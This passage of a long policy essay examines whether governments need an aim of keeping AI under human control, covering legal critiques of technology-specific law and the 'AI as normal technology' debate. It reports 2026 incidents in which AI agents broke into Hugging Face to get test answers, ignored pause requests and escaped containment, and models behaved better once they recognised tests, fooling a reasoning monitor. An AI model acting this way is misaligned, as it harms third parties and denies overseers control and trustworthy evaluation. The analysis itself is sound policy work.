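Product safety fits the booking agent better, because it covers bad design as well as intrusion. But it mostly concerns things that companies sell, and a model that never leaves the laboratory is not for sale. Legislators could extend the rules to research, as they have for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The rules would then target AI, but their aim would still be public safety.

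The September escape helps show what a separate aim would add. The model contacted a chatbot, and nobody seems to have been harmed. A government that judged its policy by deaths, thefts or financial losses would have had nothing to record. But the escape was a failure if the aim is for people to be able to stop the system when they need to, and it was serious enough for OpenAI to suspend training of its most capable models. Someone who values control only for the sake of public safety could reply that aviation authorities also investigate near misses, and do so to prevent crashes.

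That reply is strong as long as the worst outcome resembles a plane crash, a terrible but limited event that investigators can learn from. It is much weaker if a bad enough loss of control would leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

### The dispute over severity

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. A takeover here means that AI systems gain power over people and keep it. Christiano's worry starts with how models are trained. As described above, training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading.

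Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, regard AI as a normal technology. They consider takeover scenarios speculative and prefer to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The October 2026 evidence review found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but concluded that this was enough to justify continued monitoring of the capabilities that would make them possible. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk from harmful actions taken largely by its models themselves as low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

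The incidents of 2026 do not settle the dispute. A takeover would require systems that keep pursuing a goal after their task has ended, continue to run when people try to shut them down, and outmatch defenders who have AI of their own. The agents in July acted to get test answers. They sometimes got in each other's way, and some ignored others' requests to pause. OpenAI's account does not describe any attempt to survive a shutdown. All of this favours the sceptics, as does the fact that the company left out safeguards it already had.

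On the other hand, the agents took harmful actions that no human had directed, and they coordinated across tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI had early signs of this in May and did not understand them until July. Anyone who had relied on developers to notice quickly should be less confident now. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. (The company has reasons to emphasise how powerful its models are, though it also has reasons to play down a security failure.)

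The two sides can also read the same improvement differently. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A sceptic will see a problem that engineers are solving, but a pessimist will point out that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for the real world. If models increasingly recognise tests, a falling rate of bad behaviour could mean only that they behave better when tested.

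Monitoring has a similar weakness. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught the incident, but it is a small, real instance of the problem in the booking example, where the detection rate drops as the system's output becomes more convincing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

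How much the disagreement matters depends on which policy a government is considering. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control in the next decade at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. Both could support working shutdown systems, isolated training and prompt reports to anyone whose systems an agent has entered, because the risk of another incident like July's would be reason enough. They would probably disagree about a long pause or the capability limits that some AI companies have proposed, either of which could delay useful medicines along with dangerous models. The incidents so far justify treating control as a limit on what other missions may do, but giving it precedence over those missions is justified only if the first adviser is closer to the truth.

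## The legal objection to singling out a technology

A government that wants people to stay in control of AI may not need a law about AI. Many lawyers distrust laws written for a single technology, and did so long before AI was a political issue. They often appeal to technology neutrality, the principle that law should address conduct and effects, whatever technology produces them.

### The law of the horse

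Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago's law school, told a conference at the university in the mid-1990s that the law of cyberspace hardly existed as a subject. His talk, published as *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), compares it to a course on "the law of the horse", which a former dean of the law school had been proud not to offer. Courts decide many cases about horse sales, racing, veterinary care and people kicked by horses. But a student who read every case about kicks would still know little about tort law, which decides when people must pay for harm they cause. Easterbrook thought even a future horse trader would do better to study tort, property and contract.

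He advised developing a sound law of intellectual property first and then applying it to computer networks. He didn't think lawyers had finished the first step. American courts still disagreed about how far researchers could photocopy journal articles, even though the photocopier was a familiar machine. He saw little chance of doing better with a technology that was changing quickly, and he expected his own knowledge of it to be out of date in five years, "if not five months".

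Easterbrook did propose clearer rules, easier ways for people to strike bargains, and new property rights where none existed, such as in internet domain names, so that people could bid for them. A property right in domain names applies to one technology, but he based it on a general belief that people with clear rights would trade until each name belonged to whoever valued it most. The best-known critic of technology-specific law was therefore willing to target a technology when general rules left a gap.

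### Lessig on changing the technology

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was in the audience, replied that close study of cyberspace could teach lawyers something about law in general. One of the examples in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) is a ban on selling pornography to children. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. A website in the 1990s received the same kind of request from everybody, so the same ban was much harder to apply online. The ban had always relied on sellers being able to see their customers, but nobody had needed to write that down.

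Lessig identifies four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, prices and architecture. By architecture he means the physical world as people find it, including what they have built. A highway between two neighbourhoods, for example, keeps their residents apart without forbidding anything. Software constrains people online in the same way, but it can be rewritten, and governments can push people to rewrite it. So when a new technology undermines an old rule, lawmakers can change the rule or push for changes to the technology.

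Legislatures have the same choice with AI agents. If a hospital's booking agent conceals failed steps, a legislature could make it easier for patients to win compensation without proving exactly what went wrong. It could also require developers to build agents whose actions people can inspect and halt. General law encourages better design indirectly, by making companies pay for harm, but seldom specifies it.

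### Whether any technology is exceptional

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, looks for a middle position in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He places Easterbrook at one extreme and, at the other, early writers who thought of the internet almost as a separate country that no existing legal system could govern. Calo considers a technology exceptional if law or legal institutions have to change systematically to preserve an existing balance of values or, if necessary, to replace it. A few new statutes are not enough. If they were, robots would already have been exceptional in 2015, when dozens of American states had laws about them.

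Calo thinks several older technologies may qualify. Railways probably hastened the spread of the negligence rule, which makes people pay for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Radio led the United States to create a new agency, the forerunner of the Federal Communications Commission.

Calo expects robots to join the list because they combine free-flowing data with the ability to do physical harm, because people respond to them as social beings, and because they can behave in ways nobody planned. Unplanned behaviour is a particular problem for tort law, because a careless person normally pays only for foreseeable kinds of injury. If two automated systems interact in a way nobody foresaw, someone may be seriously injured and have nobody to claim against. Calo suggests that courts might have to rely less on foreseeability, and that legislators might manage more risks in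 advance, as they do with pollution.

A rule that dropped the foreseeability requirement for robots would single them out, but it would serve the centuries-old aim of compensating injured people. Most of what Calo calls exceptional is new law that serves old values. He leaves room for new aims only where he allows that the existing balance of values may need replacing.

Critics doubt that technologies have the "essential qualities" on which Calo's argument relies. Kaminski (2023) quotes the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, who warns against treating certain features of a technology's use as fixed and essential, because people keep finding new uses for it. *Does Technology Drive Law?* (Jones, 2017) tests the idea against history. If a technology's qualities drive legal change, the same sequence should occur wherever the technology arrives: it strains society, existing law falls short, and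 lawmakers make the necessary changes. Jones finds the history of the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones too varied and too political to fit this pattern, and concludes that no technology has ever been exceptional.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that AI makes particular laws inevitable. It is less damaging to Calo, because countries that start with different laws would need different changes to preserve their values, so we should not expect the same sequence everywhere. It also does not rule out an aim for AI. If law comes from political choices, as Jones argues, a country can choose to make human control of AI one of its aims. But supporters would have to argue for that aim on its merits and could not present it as required by the technology.

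### Herbosch on responsibility and existing law

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026), Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, updates the objection with two main criticisms of AI exceptionalism. First, it can weaken human responsibility, because a company that chose to use a model may plead that nobody could have understood it. Second, its proponents tend to overlook the value judgments in existing law. For example, negligence law has long balanced safety against the burden of taking precautions, and discrimination law sets out when an employer may use a test that puts one group at a disadvantage.

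Special treatment can also be designed to shield companies from ordinary duties. The RISE Act of 2025, an American bill that Herbosch mentions, would have protected AI developers from civil lawsuits over models used by learned professionals if the developers met certain transparency and documentation requirements. Most makers of professional equipment have no such protection. A developer lobbying for the bill would therefore have had an incentive to stress how different AI is.

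Herbosch mainly compares two opposite policies, the European Union's AI Act and a proposed American moratorium. The moratorium would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. The moratorium singled out AI just as much as the AI Act does, although its purpose was to protect AI from rules.

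He asks what each policy would do in liability law, which covers people whom AI systems injure, and in discrimination law. Liability law has a well-known test of negligence, the Hand formula, which takes its name from an American judge. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size:

*B < P × L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose each automated hospital booking has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing £50,000 of harm. The expected harm is £5 per booking, so a hospital that skips a reliable £2 check by staff is negligent. If better software reduces the chance to 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 50p, and the hospital can reasonably skip the check.

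Greater accuracy can therefore justify less oversight. But the AI Act, whose stated purpose is to protect people from AI's harmful effects while supporting innovation, sets separate requirements for accuracy, human oversight and explainability for systems it classes as high-risk. The hospital might therefore have to keep paying for oversight it no longer needs. Far fewer duties apply to systems outside the high-risk class, even though some can do just as much harm. A hospital that complied with the Act could still lose a negligence case, because the Act does not replace national liability law.

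Herbosch finds a similar mismatch in discrimination law. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias and take appropriate measures to address it, but it does not specify a fairness metric. A hiring model can discriminate even if its data met the Act's requirements, and a model trained on biased data may do no harm if a person catches its mistakes. An employer could therefore comply with the Act and still break discrimination law, or the reverse.

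The moratorium would have avoided this overlap but left victims with the problems they already have. A rejected job applicant cannot easily prove what happened inside a model when the employer and the developer hold all the records. Judges could work out standards case by case, but only slowly. The moratorium would probably also have overridden useful state laws, such as the Illinois law requiring employers to tell applicants when they use AI in employment decisions. Applicants who don't know that a model ranked them have little reason to challenge the ranking. Herbosch concludes that a moratorium is not neutral, since it would restrict the reach of laws that were supposed to apply to AI.

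His own proposal draws on the Pareto principle, the idea that a small share of the effort often produces most of the results. He argues that governments should concentrate on narrow procedural duties, mainly requiring developers to document how a system performs, how it was tested and what they did to improve it. These duties cost much less than restrictions on which kinds of AI a company may build. They also make existing law work better, because injured patients can use the records to prove carelessness and careful developers can use them to defend themselves.

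Herbosch accepts some rules that target AI. He approves of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both impose duties on developers of frontier models. He also thinks more advanced systems will need closer scrutiny.

He makes a convincing case that the AI Act fits poorly with these two areas of law. But both areas deal with harm to a particular person who can go to court, so the comparison cannot show how well procedural duties would work against a failure with no victim, such as the escape of OpenAI's research model in September 2026. Records are also useful only if somebody understands them, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in showed.

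### Rules for a model with no single use

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) object to general-purpose models as a target of regulation. They contrast these models with task-specific AI, which predicts one thing, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Lenders, employers and landlords use task-specific systems to make decisions about people, so these systems raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, and legislators can write common rules for them.

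The same general-purpose model might write a bedtime story and a contract. Parents worry that the story will be unsuitable for children, while the law firm worries about invented facts and leaks of confidential information. A rule for the model as a whole has to ignore these differences, so legislators must base it on technical properties such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. These properties are easy to measure but are poor indicators of most of the harms.

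A law could apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in California's vetoed bill. A research institute could cross that threshold with a model that only simulates the climate and could not write malware or deceive anyone. The law would also miss capable models trained with less computing power, as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out. Legislators could exempt climate models, but they would then have to define the models they did want to cover. A threshold can still serve as an easy-to-apply first filter if crossing it only prompts regulators to look more closely. Wang and colleagues would use such proxies sparingly, after considering the alternatives.

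Closer inspection is difficult because general-purpose models are hard to test. A bank can check a lending model against past loans whose outcomes it knows, but no comparable set of answers exists for everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do. A general-purpose model's scores on standard tests are also often a poor guide to how it performs in practice.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regulating uses and their effects instead of models. This works for uses such as bedtime stories and contracts, but to cover an unreleased model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, legislators would have to regulate the company or how it trains and tests its models.

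### Treating AI like any other product

Alexander Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration and now runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, questions why AI should be treated differently from other products. In an August interview, *Harvard Expert* (Farrar, 2026), he argues that policymakers should worry less about governing different kinds of system and more about incentives and accountability. He also thinks frontier models get disproportionate attention, even though most people will encounter AI in health care, work, education and their relationships.

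Pascal makes an exception for "truly autonomous AI agents". He hopes the Hugging Face break-in was a wake-up call, and says his centre is working on how society could deal with powerful rogue agents. He opposes a separate set of rules for each type of system, but the hazard he singles out is the one that best supports an AI-specific aim, and he believes policymakers' most important task is to say what AI should be for.

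Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues against the product approach as a whole in *AI Is Not A Product*. Like Wang and colleagues, he starts from the generality of AI models. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor may also help a criminal, and a developer cannot easily remove one ability and keep the other. But product rules mostly address one harm at a time. A court that finds a company liable for a scam gives it no credit for the children its model has taught. As each field adds its own restrictions, nobody weighs the total benefit against the total harm.

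Product regulation can handle some trade-offs. Drug regulators, for instance, approve medicines with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough. But they judge a medicine as a treatment for a particular illness, and a general-purpose model has no single use to judge it by.

Leicht's other main argument is that autonomous agents don't fit the way product law divides responsibility. Under product law, the user is usually responsible for harm from misuse and the maker for harm in normal use. This division is hard to apply to an agent that serves many people on vague instructions. Leicht thinks that addressing this with strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, could discourage companies from releasing useful agents, because they cannot predict in detail what the agents will do.

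One reply is that horses, Easterbrook's example, also act on their own, and courts have long held owners liable for at least some of the injuries the animals cause. Employers are likewise liable for many of the wrongs their staff commit at work. General law can therefore deal with things and people that act on their own, even if nobody predicted exactly what they would do.

Liability works less well for very large harms. Suppose a company with £100 billion in assets trains agents that could do £1 trillion of damage in the worst case. The company cannot lose more than it has, so fear of lawsuits gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent that damage. And if people permanently lost control of powerful AI systems, there might be no court left to award compensation.

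Leicht adds that product rules tend to miss models that companies use only internally. He would regulate inputs instead, including the companies that build AI, the computing power they need and access to the most advanced models. He accepts that this would fail to stop some scams and job losses that narrower rules might prevent.

Wang and colleagues start from the same fact about general-purpose models and want to regulate what people do with them, while Leicht would regulate what goes into making them. They disagree about what the rules should apply to, and either approach could serve an aim of keeping AI under human control.

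### Which objections reach objectives

Most of the legal objections likewise concern regulatory targets.

| Objection | What it counts against | What a supporter of an AI-specific aim could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Special laws miss general principles** (Easterbrook) | A separate body of law for AI | Pursue control through tort, contract and property law |
| **Technology does not dictate law** (Jones) | Claims that AI makes certain laws inevitable | Argue for the aim as a political choice |
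| **AI statutes fit badly with existing law** (Herbosch) | Broad duties for whole classes of AI system | Require records that help courts and regulators |
| **General-purpose models have no common use** (Wang and colleagues) | Rules triggered by a model's technical properties | Regulate uses, effects or companies |
| **AI is a product like others** (Pascal) | Separate rules for each kind of AI system | Hold companies to account for whether their agents stay under control |

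A lawyer could accept every objection in the table and still think a government has failed if people can't stop a dangerous AI system. Parts of three of the objections also apply to objectives.

Easterbrook advises legislators who don't know what is best to "let people make their own arrangements". That advice counts against any goal a government might set, including a mission to cut obesity. But bargaining protects only people who can bargain, and Hugging Face had no chance to negotiate before OpenAI's agents broke in. Easterbrook also argues that because legislators often make mistakes, they should start with arrangements that are easy to reverse. A permanent loss of control could not be reversed, so this argument gives some support to the aim of preventing it.

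Herbosch takes the values in existing law as his benchmark and would depart from them only for compelling reasons specific to AI. This puts the burden of proof on those who want new aims for AI. They would struggle to justify one for income inequality, since governments already have general aims for incomes. They have a better chance of justifying one for keeping AI under control, because until recently hardly any manufactured product could get around its owner's restrictions, so lawmakers and courts have had little occasion to weigh the values involved.

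Wang and colleagues claim that the many uses of general-purpose AI have no regulatory objective in common. The dangers of using AI for bedtime stories do differ from those of using it for contracts, but in every use it matters that people can stop an agent that is doing something harmful. Control is therefore a plausible shared objective, although a program that only writes stories needs far fewer precautions than an agent that can change hospital records.

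Someone strictly committed to technology neutrality might still object to an aim that names AI. The aim could instead be that people can stop any automated system capable of serious harm, regardless of its technology. This would also cover autopilots and trading programs. It would address Balkin's worry about rules going out of date, since it would still apply if developers replaced today's models with something quite different. The government would still need staff and tests specific to AI. But the department responsible might report mainly on autopilots, which are easier to measure, and leave AI agents for later.

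## The view that AI is a normal technology

If AI is much like earlier technologies, there seems to be little reason to govern it by aims of its own. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025.

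### What "normal" means

The slogan "AI is a normal technology" combines a description of today's AI as a tool rather than something like a new species, a prediction that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and a prescription that governments should treat AI as a tool and keep people in charge of it. A reader can accept one of these without the others. Someone might agree that the chatbots of 2025 were tools but expect the AI of 2035 to be something else, and a government that doubted the prediction could still adopt the policies if they would help whether or not it came true.

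Normal technologies can do enormous harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation, and they think AI could increase inequality, weaken the free press and make mass surveillance easier. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these dangers matter far more than a takeover by machines.

Calling AI normal does not mean that its effects are predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that the harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to signal that they were offering an alternative to AI exceptionalism.

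### Why capability takes time to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society. A better model is progress only in invention, while most of the effects on society come in later stages. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move.

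Safety is one limit on how quickly AI is adopted. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat. Errors like this are hard to find in complex models, which gives hospitals good reason to move slowly.

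Learning from experience can also be slow when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours because it could play against itself at no risk. Developing self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers could not let them learn by crashing.

Even where mistakes do little harm, people take time to change how they work, as factory owners did with electric motors. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has surely grown since then, but more recent evidence still mostly fits the prediction. In May, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' employment and wages were rising. In November,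 Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But we would also see a slow start if large effects were still a few years away.

### Control without perfect alignment

People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, often assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power whatever anyone does. They therefore focus on alignment, so that the system will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they would intervene earlier, by preventing capable systems from gaining that much power. Narayanan still defended the normal-technology view in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show.

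In their view, discussions of control dwell too much on two extremes. One is to rely on the AI system's own good behaviour. The other is to have a person approve every action, which wastes most of the benefit of automation and often turns the person into a rubber stamp. Engineers have many methods in between, several of which would suit the hospital's booking agent:

- **Least privilege:** the agent can offer appointments but cannot remove anyone from the waiting list.
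- **A circuit breaker:** the software stops the agent automatically if it cancels more than, say, 20 appointments in an hour.
- **Reversible actions:** the hospital holds a cancelled slot for two days so that staff can restore it.
- **Monitoring and audits:** staff receive an alert when the agent behaves unusually, and somebody periodically compares its records with what patients report.

None of these controls requires the agent to have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision. They also expect companies to adopt most of it without being forced to, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their best example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product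 and companies neglected safety. Regulation has to fill such gaps.

"AI as Normal Technology" treats catastrophic misalignment, in which a system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. The paper compares this to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, but the asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the matter.

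Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a system which takes instructions dangerously literally would ever be given important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before then. This argument is reasonable for systems that misbehave openly, but less reassuring about models that can recognise a test and behave better during it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, though an important one, and expect AI to help detect it.

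### Policies for people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect experts to agree about AI's risks, so they look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions were wrong. They reject the usual method of multiplying each outcome's value by its probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

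Narayanan and Kapoor first recommend reducing uncertainty. They want governments to fund research on questions such as how criminals actually use AI, and to require companies to disclose more about AI's uses and failures. Their second recommendation is to build resilience, including to harms that nobody has foreseen. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. They would therefore rely mainly on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work against fraudulent emails whoever or whatever wrote them.

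Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Its methods include licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They object that such limits would leave society dependent on a few companies, so that one leaked model or one flaw in a widely used system could do a lot of damage.

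### Thompson's argument and the three marks

Thompson calls the essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has read on AI and accepts much of what it predicts about jobs, but he disagrees with it about danger. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, he argues that every general-purpose technology brings risks that past experience does not reveal, but that AI's are worse because they are emergent. An emergent capability is one that appears in training without anyone having designed it. The builder of a steam engine could be sure that improving it would not give it an unrelated ability, such as picking locks, whereas a company that trains a model to write better software may find that it has also become better at breaking into other people's. On this view, developers do not know what they are releasing, which justifies "extraordinary"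 rules that keep some products off the market.

Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) had similarly complained that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

Thompson did not define "extraordinary", so Narayanan and Kapoor proposed three criteria. An intervention is more extraordinary if it is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm they might cause rather than harm that has occurred, especially when less restrictive alternatives exist. It is also more extraordinary if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal democratic processes, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these criteria an intervention meets, the stronger its justification needs to be.

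Licensing is a good test, because the details change the result a great deal.

| Proposal | Precautionary? | Restricts people not responsible for the harm? | Bypasses normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Congress requires a licence to release powerful models, to prevent misuse by criminals** | Yes | Yes, the criminals would do the harm | No |
| **The president imposes the same licence by emergency order** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
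| **Congress requires a licence to train and run powerful agents, to stop them from acting outside human direction** | Partly, since agents have already broken into real systems | No, the company runs the agents | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly had misuse in mind, and their marks count heavily against the first two proposals but much less against the third. A company whose agent attacks somebody differs from a toolmaker whose customer commits a burglary, because no third party chose to do harm. A licence to train and run agents could still be a bad policy, perhaps because officials lacked the skill to judge applications, but it would resemble the permits that governments require for chemical plants more than censorship. A licence for releases, by contrast, would not have covered the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

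Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restrictions will escalate. They ask whether supporters of restrictions would also ban open-weight models, require approval for every new release, or limit researchers' movement between countries. If supporters cannot say where they would stop, Narayanan and Kapoor expect their demands to grow as AI improves. The question is fair, and legislators could partly answer it by making a licensing law expire unless they renewed it.

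### Uranium, encryption and bug-finding software

Nuclear weapons are the main precedent for restricting access. Keeping them from spreading has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The effort was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no such bottleneck because researchers everywhere know the main techniques. Advanced computer chips are a possible exception, since few factories can make them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure but doubt that they keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for long, because people can download open-weight models only months behind the best. The research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026.

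The history of encryption is a warning against restricting a technology too much. The American government feared that encryption would let criminals hide their messages. It limited exports, proposed that software include a "backdoor" for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. However, encryption is mostly defensive, so its history is weaker evidence about technologies that can also be used to attack.

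Software that finds security flaws is a closer match. Programs called fuzzers feed other software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years these programs have found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so on balance the tools improved security. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major shopping sites. An AI agent also differs from a fuzzer because it may go on to exploit a flaw it finds, whereas a fuzzer only reports the flaw and a person decides what to do about it.

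The two approaches conflict less than the argument implies. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have weak security, a government programme can fix 50 a month, and a model that can break into any hospital still unprotected will be public in six months. By then the programme will have protected 300 hospitals. Delaying the model by another six months raises this to 600, and so does doubling the programme's speed. Doing both protects all 1,000 with two months to spare. Without the programme, the delay only postpones the attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restrictions may help in the short run, and they think some, such as voluntary tests before release, could give defenders useful time.

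### Where the thesis is under strain

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse. A hospital may need years to adopt a new system safely, but criminals don't have to retrain staff or satisfy regulators. Their argument against alarm about misuse depends instead on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer could differ by field.

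Thompson also raises the problem that AI may start to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their thesis would hold even then, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in institutions that a cleverer program could not redesign. By July 2026, Narayanan was more guarded. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he called the framework correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

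It is also unclear how much control people would keep in the future Narayanan expects. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which he seems to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. An executive who always follows the AI's advice is formally in charge, but in practice resembles the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

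The incidents of 2026 were harder to reconcile with this view, because they happened before deployment. The 2025 guide had said that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and concluded that policymakers could worry less about the speed of development.

It is less clear whether the incidents also support Thompson's argument about emergence. Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). But Barry writes in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already led Epoch AI to expect frontier models to be capable of such an attack. Outsiders could evidently foresee the ability, but this does not show that they could foresee agents using it uninvited.

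The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the unpredictability of AI's dangers. Thompson thinks governments should hold back products whose dangers nobody can foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should prepare for shocks in general, because a government cannot know in advance which products to hold back. Their approach is better as long as society can recover from the worst shock.

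### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published a long response to the incidents, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI's progress would be, and so how quickly it could advance in a field such as cybersecurity. They now think it plausible that AI will tip the balance towards attackers, and they want urgent action.

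They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that money spent on control will probably do more good than money spent on alignment. But they think controlling more capable agents will take new research, so they disagree with security experts who think decades-old methods are enough. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how AI companies run themselves.

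Kapoor and Narayanan think events have supported another of their predictions, that warning signs would appear gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding what they had done and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. But these are only the cases we know about, and an agent that hid its actions well would not be among them.

These are substantial concessions, particularly the one about precautions, which the original essay relied on commercial pressure to produce. But they do not refute the prediction about the economy, which concerns how quickly ordinary organisations change. The thesis now looks stronger on jobs and growth than on what happens inside AI companies.

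### The aims inside the thesis

Resilience is a general aim. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better prepared for both a flood and a rogue AI agent. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to protect the free press and fair labour markets whatever happens with AI, and they think it would be highly counterproductive to treat existing dangers such as bioterrorism as AI risks. These positions fit the view that AI governance needs no aims of its own.

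But "AI as Normal Technology" also calls reducing uncertainty about AI a "first-rate policy goal". A government could have excellent hospitals and low crime and still fail at this goal if it did not know how often AI agents exceeded their instructions. Reducing uncertainty can be a goal in its own right even if its purpose is safety. Space agencies search for asteroids to keep people safe, for example, but judge these programmes by how many asteroids they find.

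The thesis includes an even plainer AI-specific aim. Narayanan and Kapoor open by describing AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they call this a goal. They deny that reaching it takes drastic measures. Neither they nor those who fear a takeover think losing control would be acceptable, so the two sides disagree mostly about how hard control is to keep and what governments may do to keep it.

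Their newest project moves further in this direction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL in November. It will study how institutions can adapt to AI, and will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to give early warning of AI's effects. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve, which is sensible because AI has advanced quickly on tasks whose results are easy to check.

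### Measures that both camps accept

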